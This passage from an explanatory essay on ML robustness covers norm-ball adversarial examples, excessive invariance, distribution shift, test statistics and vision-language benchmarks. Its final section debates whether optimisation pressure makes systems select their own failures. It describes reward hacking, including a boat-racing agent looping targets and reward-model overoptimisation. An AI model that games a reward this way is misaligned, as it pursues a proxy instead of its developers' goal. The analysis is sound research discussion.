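min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

where θ stands for the classifier's parameters, δ for the change, y for the correct label and L for the error. The usual search takes ten steps per image and makes each round of training about nine times as expensive.

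Sometimes researchers can even prove that no change in the ball alters the answer, which testing alone can't establish.

### The hidden premise

Local robustness requires a model's answer to stay the same throughout the norm ball, which is desirable only if the correct answer does too. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) point out in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* that the usual definition of an adversarial example assumes it does.

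The assumption can fail even for a simple image. Take a handwritten 7, white on black, in a grid of 28 by 28 pixels. Its top bar is a line seven pixels long and one pixel thick. One person shifts every pixel by 0.1, so that black becomes very dark grey and white becomes slightly dull. Another erases the bar. The L2 distances are

√(784 × 0.1²) = 2.8  and  √(7 × 1²) ≈ 2.65

| Change | L0 | L2 | L∞ | What a person sees |
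| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shift every pixel by 0.1 | 784 | 2.8 | 0.1 | A slightly faded 7 |
| Erase the seven-pixel bar | 7 | 2.65 | 1 | A 1 |

Erasing the bar changes the correct answer, but both L2 and L0 rank it as a smaller change than fading the 7. A classifier that is robust within an L2 radius of 2.8 around this 7 must therefore classify the 1 as a 7. A radius of 2.6 removes that requirement but also allows the classifier to misclassify the faded 7. L∞ ranks this pair correctly but works less well for faint strokes, as the experiments below show.

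Photographs have the same problem. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, show a picture of a tennis ball and a strawberry. Removing the ball changes the picture by 23.2 in L2 norm, while a change of 24.3 spread over the whole picture is nearly imperceptible.

The braking car's camera might produce a greyscale frame of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, in which a distant pedestrian covers 10 by 30 pixels and differs from the road behind by 0.5 in each. Erasing the pedestrian is a change of √300 × 0.5 ≈ 8.7. Changing every pixel by 0.01, which hardly anyone would notice, is a change of √2,073,600 × 0.01 = 14.4. A detector that ignored every change of up to 14.4 would have to give the same answer with and without the pedestrian.

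A classifier can fail in two ways. It has excessive *sensitivity* if its answer changes when the correct answer does not, and excessive *invariance* if its answer stays the same when the correct answer changes. A classifier that labels every image a 7 is an extreme case of excessive invariance.

### Experiments on excessive invariance

Jacobsen, Tramèr and their colleagues looked for excessive invariance in classifiers that others had built to be robust. They used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, because no one had achieved robustness in balls of substantial size on any other image task.

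To make the L0 images, the researchers took a digit, say an 8, and searched the training data for the most similar image of a different digit. The search could rotate each candidate by up to 20 degrees and shift, slant or resize it. They then compared the 8 with the best match, perhaps a 3, and grouped the pixels that differed substantially into clusters. Often only one cluster mattered, such as the strokes that close the left side of an 8. They tried every combination of clusters and used a separate network to pick the result that looked most like a real digit. Successful images differed from the originals in 25.9 pixels on average.

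For L∞, the researchers moved every pixel towards its value in an image of another digit, by at most 0.3 or 0.4. One of them also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the limits.

Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. The researchers counted an alteration as successful if at least 70% of the people agreed on a new label. The 2020 paper gives a success rate of 55% for the L0 images, though the text of the 2019 paper gives 48%. For L∞, 21% succeeded at a radius of 0.3 and 37% at 0.4. Of the images made by hand at 0.4, 88% succeeded. Everyone gave the same label to 98 out of 100 unaltered digits.

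One classifier came with a proof that, for 87% of the test images, no L∞ change of up to 0.4 could move its answer away from the original label. On the 100 automatically made images at that radius, it gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with the people 63% of the time. On the handmade images, it agreed with them 12% of the time. The proof was correct, but the classifier was wrong on these images because it kept the original label when the people no longer chose it.

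These percentages don't estimate how often the classifier would fail in use, because the researchers designed the images to change the correct answer. They do show that the 87% cannot be accuracy under attack in the ordinary sense of "accuracy".

Tramèr and colleagues also compared five hardened classifiers with an undefended one on the images that people had labeled differently after they were altered. The undefended classifier agreed with the new labels on 80% of the L0 images, and the hardened ones on 27% to 58%. At an L∞ radius of 0.4, the undefended classifier agreed on 51% and the hardened ones on 8% to 27%. The 2019 results were less clear. The undefended classifier agreed on 54% of the L0 images, slightly less than two of the hardened ones, and matched none of the new labels on the L∞ images.

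Classifiers that differed only in their training radius provide better evidence that hardening was the cause. As Tramèr and colleagues increased the L∞ radius from 0 to 0.4, the classifiers became more robust by the usual measure but agreed with people less. Even training with a radius below 0.1 made them more vulnerable than no hardening.

Jacobsen and colleagues give a simple example of how this can happen. Suppose a digit classifier first turns every pixel below 0.5 black and every other pixel white. This makes it very robust in L∞, because most pixels are already nearly black or white and a change of 0.4 rarely pushes one across the threshold. But if somebody turns a 1 into a 4 by adding strokes of brightness 0.4, a person can see the grey strokes, while the classifier turns them black and still processes the image as a 1.

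Such a classifier can still score well on ordinary tests because the test digits are neat, centred and free of faint strokes. Training on slightly rotated and shifted digits helped, but classifiers trained this way with a large radius still agreed with people less than the undefended classifier did.

### Later results

These experiments are several years old and used very simple pictures, but Bartoldson and colleagues found a similar problem in CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles. The usual L∞ radius for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, or about 0.03, far smaller than in the digit experiments. Their best classifier reached 74% accuracy under attack, a record at the time, and they predicted that with larger models and more data this would level off at about 90%.

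They then showed people images that had fooled their classifier. From this small study they estimated that people would also score only about 90% on attacked images, because roughly one in ten no longer fitted its original label. For example, the attack had turned a picture of a horse into something that people would not call a horse. The classifier was therefore about 16 percentage points below human performance, although it was 26 points below a perfect score. A score close to 100% would be a bad sign, since the classifier would have to ignore changes that people can see.

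However, hardening doesn't always move a classifier away from human perception. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) looked for images that differ as much as possible while producing the same response inside a network. For networks hardened at an L∞ radius of 4/255, these images were on average easier to interpret than those from an ordinary network. Hardening may therefore improve what a network responds to in general while still making it overlook particular changes that matter.

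Network design can also reduce excessive invariance. According to *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), networks whose structure accounts for rotation are significantly less vulnerable to such geometric attacks.

### Learning the perturbation set from examples

No formula describes fog or evening light well, but engineers can photograph them. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning Perturbation Sets for Robust Machine Learning*, start with pairs of images in which one is an altered version of the other, such as the same room under two different lamps. They train a network to summarise each alteration as a short list of numbers, z, and a generator g to apply z to an image. The perturbation set is

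S(x) = { g(z, x) : ‖z‖ ≤ ε }

This is still a norm ball, but each point z in it describes a change instead of being a change to pixels. A small step in z might make a whole scene slightly foggier. The radius also has a clearer meaning, because researchers can choose it so that the ball covers a given share of the alterations in their data.

Wong and Kolter tried this on CIFAR-10 with 12 kinds of blur, weather and digital distortion. An ordinary classifier was 67.0% accurate on the distorted images, and one trained against the learned set was 90.3% accurate. Against the worst distortion within a radius that covered half of the data, the ordinary classifier scored 17.8%, one hardened with an L∞ ball scored 50.7%, and the one trained against the learned set scored 66.1%. The classifier trained against the learned set also did well on three distortions that were not in its training data.

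In another experiment, networks had to identify materials in photographs of about a thousand scenes under 25 lighting conditions. Compared with simply training on all the photographs, training with the learned set raised accuracy from 27.1% to 35.4% against the worst lighting in the largest set, but lowered it from 45.2% to 41.7% under the lighting conditions in the data.

This method assumes that the pairs cover the changes that matter and that the correct answer is the same for both images in a pair. If nobody photographed a crossing in dense fog, the learned set for the braking car may contain only light fog. Wong and Kolter check that the set contains a close match for each real alteration, but a set containing every possible image would also pass. They also check that real alterations are likely under the model, which counts against such a set. Neither check can detect a kind of alteration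 missing from the data.

Later work defines the ball over something other than pixels. *Interpretable but Fragile?* (2026) studies classifiers that choose a label by first identifying human-readable concepts. It certifies how much such a classifier can withstand changes to an image generator's internal code or to the concepts themselves. *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses text prompts to define changes in colour, style, texture or background. For example, making a samosa rounder can change the model's answer to "gyoza". These changes are easier to interpret than pixel distances but harder to check. The paper acknowledges that semantic variation "lacks a standard quantitative ground truth", and relies partly on looking at examples.

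### Safe and unsafe directions

Muthukumar and colleagues proposed a different solution in 2025. They keep changes to pixels but measure them in a way that depends on the image and on the direction of the change. A direction is *unsafe* at an image x if moving far enough along it changes the correct label. The threat of a change δ is

threat(x, δ) = max over unsafe u of max(⟨δ, u⟩, 0) / g(x, u)

where ⟨δ, u⟩ is how far δ goes in the direction u, and g(x, u) is how far one can go in that direction before the label changes. A change that goes straight to the point where the label changes has a threat of 1.

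Nobody knows exactly where the correct label changes, so the researchers estimate it from training images. They choose 50 representative images from each of the other classes, treat the direction towards each image as unsafe, and assume by default that the label changes halfway to that image.

In the digit example, suppose one representative is the 1 left after erasing the 7's bar. The distance to it is √7, so the assumed boundary is at √7 / 2. Erasing the bar covers the whole distance and has a threat of 2. Shifting every pixel by 0.1 fades the bar by a tenth, so it covers a tenth of the distance and has a threat of 0.2. Ranking the two changes by threat therefore corrects the order given by L2.

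The researchers tested the measure on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They applied 150 distortions, such as blur, noise and snow at various strengths, to 5,000 photographs. In L∞, many of these harmless distortions were as large as the difference between photographs of different classes. With the new measure, a single threshold included most distortions and excluded the changes of class. DreamSim, a network trained on people's judgements of similarity, did about as well, but it needs those judgements and attackers can fool it too.

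The main assumption is that straight lines towards a sample of training images show how the correct answer can change. If the sample contains nothing like the 1 without its bar, the measure may give erasing the bar a low threat. The halfway point is also only a convention. The exact measure would never require a perfect classifier to make a mistake, but the estimate might.

The threat score also doesn't measure danger to people. Strong weather distortions scored high because they remove most of the information in the picture, so a threshold can exclude them from the perturbations a classifier must withstand. That is reasonable for naming objects in photographs, but a self-driving car must still avoid hitting people in fog too thick to see through.

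Among six hardened classifiers, the best one's accuracy rose from 25% to 32% when the changes had to have a low threat under the new measure as well as stay within 16/255 in L∞. The attacks were generated for the L∞ ball and then pulled back into the smaller set, so attacks designed for the new measure from the start might well have lowered the accuracy again.

### Uses of norm-ball results in safety work

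A norm ball is useful as a diagnostic. If a detector stops detecting a pedestrian when every pixel changes by 0.01, something is wrong with what it has learned, even if no attacker will ever make that change. Jacobsen and colleagues, though critical of the norm ball, call robustness within it "a useful benchmark task". A small radius is best for diagnosis because the correct answer is more likely to stay the same. Failures are more informative than passes, since a detector can pass by ignoring too much of the image.

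A ball can also represent bounded sensor error. Suppose the car measures its distance from a pedestrian to within 0.5 m and its own speed to within 0.2 m/s. The true values then lie in a small box around the readings, which is an L∞ ball with a different scale for each measurement. At readings of 27 m and 15 m/s, the car seems to have 0.75 m to spare, as it needs 26.25 m to stop. In the worst case, though, the pedestrian is 26.5 m away and the car is doing 15.2 m/s, so it needs

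15.2 × 0.5 + 15.2² / (2 × 6) ≈ 26.85 m

and doesn't stop in time. A controller that starts braking at a reading of 27.4 m would be safe everywhere in the box. This calculation checks the safety property directly, so it doesn't assume that the correct answer is constant.

Random camera noise can also fit in a norm ball. If each of 784 pixels has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, the L2 norm of the noise is nearly always close to √784 × 0.01 = 0.28, and a ball of radius 0.31 covers well over 99% of frames. Mud on the lens or a failed row of pixels doesn't fit, because it changes a few pixels by a lot.

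Finally, a norm-ball attack can give a lower bound on what an attacker can do. If B is the ball and S is everything the attacker is able to do, then

B ⊆ S implies max over B of the harm ≤ max over S of the harm

Bartoldson and colleagues' classifier gave the original label for 74% of attacked images. An attacker who has full knowledge of the classifier and can change every pixel by up to 8/255 can therefore defeat it on up to 26% of images. If the correct label has changed for about ten of those 26 percentage points, roughly 16% remain as successful attacks. An attacker with more freedom can defeat it on at least as many images, and possibly far more.

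The bound applies only if the attacker can make every change in the ball. An attacker who sticks a printed patch on a wall can greatly change the pixels showing the patch but can't adjust the rest of the frame. A successful norm-ball attack therefore doesn't show that the patch will work, and a proof of robustness within a small L∞ ball doesn't rule it out.

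## Changes in the distribution of conditions

A norm ball contains altered versions of a single input. A system can also become more dangerous when the conditions it handles badly start to occur more often, even if no input is altered in this way.

### Perturbing one input and shifting a distribution

An insurer whose software has rejected an applicant may want to know whether slightly different figures would have led to the same decision. In *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations*, Scher and Trügler (2022) distinguish this question about one prediction from distribution shift, which concerns how accurate a model remains across all its inputs when they no longer resemble the training data.

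Even for one input, the distance to the nearest failure is a poor guide to how likely a random error is to cause one. Scher and Trügler instead compute the probability that a realistic error changes the prediction. One of their test cases is a program that predicts fog at an airport. In a hypothetical example, its forecast would flip on Monday if the thermometer read 0.5 °C too high, and on Tuesday if the wind gauge read 1 m/s too high. If the thermometer's errors have a standard deviation of 0.1 °C and the wind gauge's 2 m/s, Monday's forecast has less than a one-in-a-million chance of flipping and Tuesday's has about a 31% chance, even though Monday's forecast looks more fragile from the raw numbers.

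The two questions are connected because this calculation needs a distribution of errors, which can also shift, for instance as the thermometer ages.

### Kinds of distribution shift

A *distribution shift* occurs when the joint distribution of inputs and their correct answers differs between training or testing and use. For language models, *The Science of Evaluating Foundation Models* (2025) gives the example of language that varies between regions, demographic groups and platforms.

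In *covariate shift*, the distribution of inputs P(x) changes but the relation P(y | x) between an input and its correct answer does not. If a car developed in a desert city moves to a foggy port, its camera produces more grey images, but an image that shows a pedestrian in one city would also show a pedestrian in the other.

In *label shift*, the frequency of each class, P(y), changes, but its appearance, P(x | y), does not. Pedestrians are rarer on a country road than outside a school, for example, but look much the same. A detector might find 99.9% of pedestrians and raise a false alarm in 0.2% of frames without one, in both places. Where one frame in 100 contains a pedestrian, about 83% of the detector's alarms are correct. Where one frame in 10,000 does, only about 5% are correct, and a car that braked at every alarm would nearly always brake for nothing.

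Deploying a system can also change the conditions it operates in. Drivers whose cars brake by themselves may pay less attention to the road. If drivers used to prevent a collision in 90% of the cases where the software failed, and now do so in 70%, collisions triple with no change to the software. Pedestrians who learn that these cars stop may step out more boldly. Engineers can photograph the foggy port before any cars arrive there, but they can't observe how drivers behave after a year with the system until some drivers have had it for a year.

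### Low sun at a crossing

Consider all the scenes in which the braking car has to stop for a pedestrian. In 0.1% of them the sun is low and shines into the camera. The system fails in one in 100 of these scenes and in one in a million of the others, so its overall failure rate is

0.001 × 10⁻² + 0.999 × 10⁻⁶ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵

Low sun accounts for about 91% of the failures. The total therefore depends almost entirely on how often the sun is low:

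| Share of scenes with low sun | Overall failure rate | Compared with the original |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10⁻⁶ | one-eleventh |
| 0.1% | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | the same |
| 0.2% | 2.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.9 times |
| 1% | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 9 times |
| 100% | 10⁻² | 909 times |

The system responds to a given scene the same way in every row. A test programme that ran only around midday would produce the first row. The share might double if the maker started selling the car further north, or if working hours changed and more people drove home at sunset. The last row describes someone who always chooses low sun, such as a fraudster who wants a car to hit him and steps out only when the sun is right behind him. He doesn't need a printed patch, and this weakness is all he needs to know about the software.

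Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Perturbations Propagate*, tested six small language models on text in which they had replaced some tokens (words or pieces of words). The replacements were either random or chosen to make the model's predictions worse. Both versions changed the same positions, but the chosen tokens disrupted all six models more.

### The worst distribution in a set

Ordinary training minimises a model's average error on data from P. *Distributionally robust optimisation* minimises the worst average error over a set of distributions:

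min over θ of max over Q in U(P) of E_Q[ L(f_θ(x), y) ]

Here θ and L are the model's parameters and error, as in training against attacks, and U(P) is a set of distributions around P. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) mentions two ways to choose this set. The set can contain all distributions close to P, or the designers can define groups of examples and minimise the error on the worst group.

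The worst failure rate depends largely on the designers' choice of U(P). If they let the share of low sun vary between 0 and 0.2%, the rate is 2.1 × 10⁻⁵. If they make low sun a group of its own, it is 10⁻², nearly 500 times higher. Both calculations are correct, so the designers have to decide which mixes of conditions the car must withstand.

A statistical distance alone does not determine which changes in distribution are relevant. Suppose U(P) contains every distribution obtainable by moving 0.1% of the probability from some scenes to others. Doubling the share of low sun is one such move. The maximum failure rate over U(P), however, comes from the most harmful move, which puts the whole 0.1% on scenes where the system is certain to fail. The failure rate then rises to about 10⁻³, some 48 times the rate after doubling. Changes in weather do not tend to concentrate probability on the scenes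 that the software gets wrong, so this set is too pessimistic for a change of season. It may be suitable for modelling an attacker who can influence one scene in a thousand.

A group can also include cases that are worse than the group as a whole, such as low sun reflected off a wet road. Dividing the data into finer groups soon leaves too few examples in each. A million scenes include about 1,000 with low sun, and if one in 50 of those also has a wet road and a pedestrian in dark clothes, the worst-case calculation for that group uses only about 20 scenes. If the data contain no flooded roads, reweighting cannot add any.

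### Testing in proportion to use

An *operational profile* lists the conditions in which people will use a system and the expected share of each. It adds frequencies to the operational design domain. If testers draw their cases in these proportions, the failure rate in the tests estimates the failure rate in use.

Drawing cases this way is inefficient when rare conditions cause most of the failures. Ten thousand tests of the braking car would include about ten scenes with low sun, and the car would have a 90% chance of passing all 10,000. The engineers would learn more by testing each condition separately and applying the weights afterwards. A thousand tests in low sun should produce about ten failures, a rate of 10⁻², which the engineers would then multiply by 0.1%. If the profile changes later, they can recalculate the overall rate without repeating the tests, as long as the failure rate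 within each condition has stayed the same.

The tests often produce no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance that n independent trials all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when n is about 3/p, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. After n trials without a failure, engineers can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/n, a result known as the *rule of three*. To show that a rate is below 10⁻⁶, they need about 3 million trials without a failure. If they allow for one failure, they need about 4.7 million.

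The trials have to be independent and representative of use, and both conditions are hard to meet. A camera that takes 10 frames a second produces 3 million frames in 83 hours, but successive frames are nearly identical, and 83 hours of driving might include only a few hundred encounters with pedestrians. The software must also stay the same, so after an update the engineers need to repeat the trials or argue that the update can't have made anything worse.

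Even 3 million independent successes provide little evidence about rare conditions. About 3,000 of the trials would have low sun, which bounds the failure rate in low sun at only 10⁻³. A fraudster who exploits low sun could therefore face a system that fails a thousand times as often as the overall bound of 10⁻⁶, and the test result would still be valid for the operational profile it came from.

### Early evidence on artificial and natural changes

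Real pictures of fog, snow and low sun are expensive to collect, but a program can add fog to any picture at almost no cost. Taori and colleagues call a shift *synthetic* if researchers create it by modifying existing images, and *natural* if the images are unmodified. If robustness to synthetic shifts reliably carried over to natural ones, testers could worry less about choosing the right shifts.

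Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2019), in *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?*, looked at a narrower question, which was whether training against norm-ball attacks helps with ordinary disturbances. They trained networks to tell birds, dogs, insects, primates and fish apart. One network had standard training, and each of four others trained against a different attack. The score is a network's accuracy on disturbed images divided by its accuracy on clean ones, so 1 means no loss:

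| Disturbance | Standard network | Networks trained against attacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gaussian noise | 0.81 | 0.91–0.96 |
| Blur | 0.78 | 0.91–0.94 |
| Loss of contrast | 0.87 | 0.73–0.78 |
| Change of colour | 0.72 | 0.61–0.69 |
| Mean of all ten disturbances | 0.85 | 0.84–0.85 |

The training did work against attacks. Under the simplest attack, in which the attacker has full knowledge of the network, the standard network scored 0.02 and the networks with this training scored 0.41 to 0.62. Another network, trained on all ten disturbances, scored 0.97 on those disturbances but only 0.02 under the same attack.

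Laugros and colleagues concluded that the two kinds of robustness are independent. The means fit that conclusion, but they are equal only because large gains on noise and blur offset losses on contrast, colour and several other disturbances. This matters if one disturbance causes most of the harm. Low sun can wash out the contrast in an image, so training against attacks might make the braking car perform worse in the scenes that produce 91% of its failures.

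Taori and colleagues then tested natural shifts on a much larger scale, with 204 classifiers trained on the ImageNet photographs and 213 test conditions. More accurate classifiers usually do better under a shift too, so the researchers first worked out β, the accuracy under the shift that one would expect from a classifier's ordinary accuracy. They define *effective robustness* as the excess over this expectation:

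ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

where acc₁ is accuracy on the standard test and acc₂ is accuracy under the shift. One of the natural shifts was ImageNetV2, a new set of photographs that Benjamin Recht, one of the paper's authors, had earlier collected with colleagues by repeating the procedure behind the original test. Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness to image corruptions, and −0.05 with robustness to norm-ball attacks. A correlation of 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 none.

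Training on larger and more varied collections of images was the only approach that helped with several natural shifts, and it did not always help. At best it reduced the loss of accuracy on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 to 7.5 percentage points. Classifiers hardened by training against attacks had mixed results. On neighbouring frames of video, they did 6.7 points better on average than expected from their ordinary accuracy, but the hardened versions of one standard network were 8.5 points less accurate there than the undefended version. On a collection of paintings, sculptures and other renditions, one hardened classifier did 5.7 points better than its undefended counterpart.

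Effective robustness suits researchers who want to know whether a technique adds anything, but not engineers who must pick a classifier. In an example from Taori and colleagues, one classifier's accuracy drops from 80% to 75% under a shift, and another's drops from 90% to 76%. They call the first more robust because it loses less accuracy. But the second makes fewer mistakes both before and after the shift, so it is the better choice unless conditions are likely to shift even further.

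### Recent vision and language models

More recent work on driving scenes is kinder to synthetic tests. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, tested programs that label every pixel of a street scene as road, person, car and so on. All of them had trained on ordinary street scenes from Germany and neighbouring countries. The researchers compared their scores under 15 artificial corruptions with their scores on real pictures taken at night and in fog, rain and snow. The average scores had a correlation of 0.759, but individual conditions varied widely:

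| Artificial corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Artificial frost predicted performance in real fog better than artificial fog did. A test that resembles the real condition in name or appearance is therefore not always the best predictor of performance in that condition.

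These results don't directly contradict those of Taori and colleagues. Agnihotri and colleagues compared raw scores, so part of the correlation may just mean that better programs do better everywhere. A correlation also shows only which program is likely to do best in real snow. If every program scored 30 points lower in real snow than in artificial snow, the correlation would be the same, and the best program might still be too dangerous to use.

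Other results suggest that training a model on certain changes often protects it only against similar ones. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, trained classifiers on photographs overlaid with coloured geometric patterns. The classifiers became more robust to new arrangements of the patterns, but not to new colours. *Uniformity First* (2025) reports that methods for adapting vision-language models to natural shifts during use made them perform worse on corrupted images.

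Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025), in *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!*, tested language models on natural changes from Wikipedia's edit history. They gave models a question about a passage, then replaced the passage with an edited version that still contained the answer. On the simplest question sets, 16 older and smaller models lost at most about 1.5% of their score. On DROP, which requires steps such as counting and arithmetic, 13 larger models lost 22% on average. GPT-4o lost 6% to 8% on two sets of hard cases that the researchers had assembled from the older models' failures.

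The hard cases show that natural edits can mislead a strong model, but not how often. The figure for DROP may also be too high, because an edit to one number might change the correct result of a calculation while the old answer still appears somewhere in the passage. When people checked 210 of the older models' failures, they could still find the correct answer in 86% of them, but this check covered only a simpler question set.

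Wu and colleagues also found that training on artificial edits helped older models handle natural ones, sometimes more than training on natural edits did. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) presents the more general view that training against attacks makes a model less sensitive to shifts in its inputs. The evidence for language models is thin. *On Adversarial Robustness and Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Large Language Models* (Yang, Tab and colleagues, 2024) compared the two kinds of robustness in three models that are now old, and found no clear relation in one, a negative relation in another and a positive relation in the third. One of its four test sets had only 100 examples.

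A smaller drop in performance can also be misleading. After one model in Wu and colleagues' study trained on natural edits, its drop on hard edited passages shrank from 32% to 18%. Its score on those passages rose from 47.6 to 51.9, but its score on the originals fell from 70.5 to 63.4. More than half of the reduction in the gap came from doing worse on the originals.

### Safety-critical cases behind a good average

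*VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested nine vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, on images altered in 133 ways. Depending on the model, between 64% and 91% of the mild alterations lowered accuracy on a general set of questions by at most one percentage point. Each model's worst alteration lowered accuracy by between 26 and 34 points. Molmo2-8B had the largest share of harmless mild alterations but also the largest worst-case loss, 33.9 points. That loss adds about a quarter of a point to the model's average loss over all 133 alterations.

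People would have trouble guessing which alterations harm the models most. Severe darkening lowered scores by 1.6 points on average, while a mild blur like that of patterned glass lowered them by 8.1. A form of upsampling, which changes an image's resolution, was among the most harmful. Ordinary software may resample images before a model receives them, so a developer could introduce a serious weakness with a routine change to the image processing. All nine models have openly available weights and at most about 30 billion parameters, and larger commercial models may have different weaknesses.

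Averages can also hide changes in both directions. Sui, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, found across 13 models that mild corruption can raise accuracy while making the probabilities behind the answers less reliable. Some of the extra correct answers came from models switching unstably from wrong answers to right ones. *CNS-Bench* (2025) found that the ranking of image classifiers changes with the strength of a shift, which a single overall average can't show. For example, the best classifier in light snow may not be the best in heavy snow.

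Average accuracy weights each condition by its share of the test set, which may differ from its share in use. Weighting by an operational profile, an estimate of how often each condition occurs in use, corrects this. Average accuracy also counts a harmless mistake as much as a fatal one, which can be corrected by measuring harm instead. Even with both corrections, the average describes safety only under the expected mix of conditions.

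A second braking system might fail in 2 × 10⁻⁵ of scenes whatever the light. The system from the low-sun example has a lower average failure rate, 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, and remains safer overall until low sun makes up about 0.19% of scenes. Above that share the second system is safer, and in low sun itself it fails 500 times less often. The original is the better choice for a buyer who drives only around midday, but a manufacturer that can't control where and when its customers drive has good reason to prefer the second system.

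## When the system's own optimisation seeks out the failure

A fraudster who waits for low sun chooses the condition in which the braking car fails. The car's own software can also select the cases in which it fails. Suppose the planner compares 1,000 possible paths round a parked van, scores each for safety and speed, and takes the path with the highest score. For one path in 1,000, on average, the scoring software makes a serious mistake, such as taking a reflection in a puddle for open road, and scores a dangerous path above every good one. A planner that chose at random would take a dangerous path 0.1% of the time. A planner that takes the highest score does so whenever the software makes at least one of these mistakes among the 1,000 paths. If the mistakes are independent, that happens about 63% of the time, which is also how often an attacker would succeed with 1,000 independent tries,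 each with a 1 in 1,000 chance.

Nobody has attacked this car. AI alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, disagree about whether a safety property needs adversarial robustness in a case like this.

### The argument from selection

The argument that it does has three premises:

1. The system, or the process that trains it, searches for options with high scores.
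2. The score has errors, or the safeguard that limits the search does, so some harmful options score well or get through.
3. The search finds these errors more often than chance would.

If all three are true, testers who measure a safeguard on typical options will underestimate how often it fails on the options the system chooses. The safety property then has to hold for those options.

The search can happen during training. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many responses, and the training process strengthens whatever earns a high reward. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives an old example, in which an agent in a boat-racing game learned to collect the same targets over and over instead of finishing the race. This is *reward hacking*, completing a task in an unintended way because that earns more reward or earns it more easily.

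"Adversarially robust" can mean that a score holds up against someone who wants a high score and a bad outcome. It can also have a weaker meaning, that high scores still go with good outcomes when the search is intense. The argument needs only the weaker sense, but the two differ little when the score and the real goal depend on the same scarce resource. For example, if a planner's score counts only arrival time, every second the car saves by not slowing for pedestrians raises the score, so a planner that gives pedestrians no weight will drive much like one designed to harm them.

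### Objections and replies

Some researchers object that this argument starts from a system that is already broken. In their view, if a system looks for ways round its safeguards, its designers have made a serious mistake elsewhere. Safeguards that hold only because the system is too weak to break them will also fail once it becomes more capable, so the designers should build a system that doesn't look for harmful options. On this view, a public website needs adversarial robustness because it has attackers, but a system with the right goals has none. The objection disputes the argument's first premise, at least for well-designed systems.

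The usual reply is that a system can select a failure without malice. Soviet factory managers didn't have to hate the government to game their production targets, since gaming them was the easiest way to meet them. The planner in the puddle example isn't trying to hit anything either. Its designers gave it the right goal and an imperfect measure of that goal, so their "mistake somewhere else" is the error in the second premise. Designers who believe they have avoided the mistake still need to search for adversarial cases, in which an option satisfies their measure and does harm.

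Another objection is that people behave well without adversarially robust values. A brilliant author who cared only about convincing you of something false could probably write a book that convinced you, and cults have persuaded people to give up their possessions and their freedom. Yet most people act decently most of the time, partly because they don't seek out what would most distort their judgement. Similarly, users could break early chatbots with some effort, but the chatbots did not steer conversations towards the inputs that would break them, so other users were mostly unaffected. A system with flawed values might therefore be safe as long as it doesn't push its own judgement to extremes. The objection also disputes the first premise, by denying that a useful system has to search so hard.

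The human example is real evidence, but a person considers only a handful of options, slowly, and among other people who can object. Developers want AI systems partly because these systems can consider far more options. This reply is weaker for a system that only imitates people, though such a system is unlikely to do much better than they do.

The third objection is that an agent can avoid situations that would mislead it. A sensible agent would use its planner with care, as it would any other tool. A driver who knows that she misjudges distances at night slows down rather than trying to work out the fastest speed she could get away with. An agent could likewise refuse to consider plans so unusual that it can't score them reliably. Its search would then lead away from the errors, contrary to the third premise.

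This works only if the agent can tell where its scores are unreliable, and that judgement can be wrong too. Suppose the car has a second check that catches 99 out of 100 overrated paths, independently of the first score. The chance that the planner takes a dangerous path falls from 63% to about 1%. If the planner compares 100,000 paths instead of 1,000, the chance returns to 63%. If the second check also classifies reflections as open road, it doesn't help with puddles.

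The dispute is therefore partly about how hard systems search, how rare the errors are, and how much harm the selected errors do. Researchers can measure some of these quantities.

### Reward models under selection

Developers of language models often train a *reward model* to predict which of two answers a person would prefer, and then train the language model to earn high scores from it. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens to the answers as the search for high scores becomes more intense. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) in place of human judges. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with this model and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of the pairs. The search used only the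 smaller model's score, which was a proxy for the large model's "true" score.

In one kind of search, called best-of-n, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks its favourite. The other kind was reinforcement learning. With both, the true score rose at first and then fell, although the proxy's score kept rising. For best-of-n, the true score followed the formula

R = d(α − βd), where d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n

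Here d measures how far the selected answers have moved from the language model's usual ones, α sets the early gain and β the later loss. The score peaks at d = α/(2β). With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.2, the formula gives:

| Answers to choose from (n) | Distance (d) | True score (R) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 1,400 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

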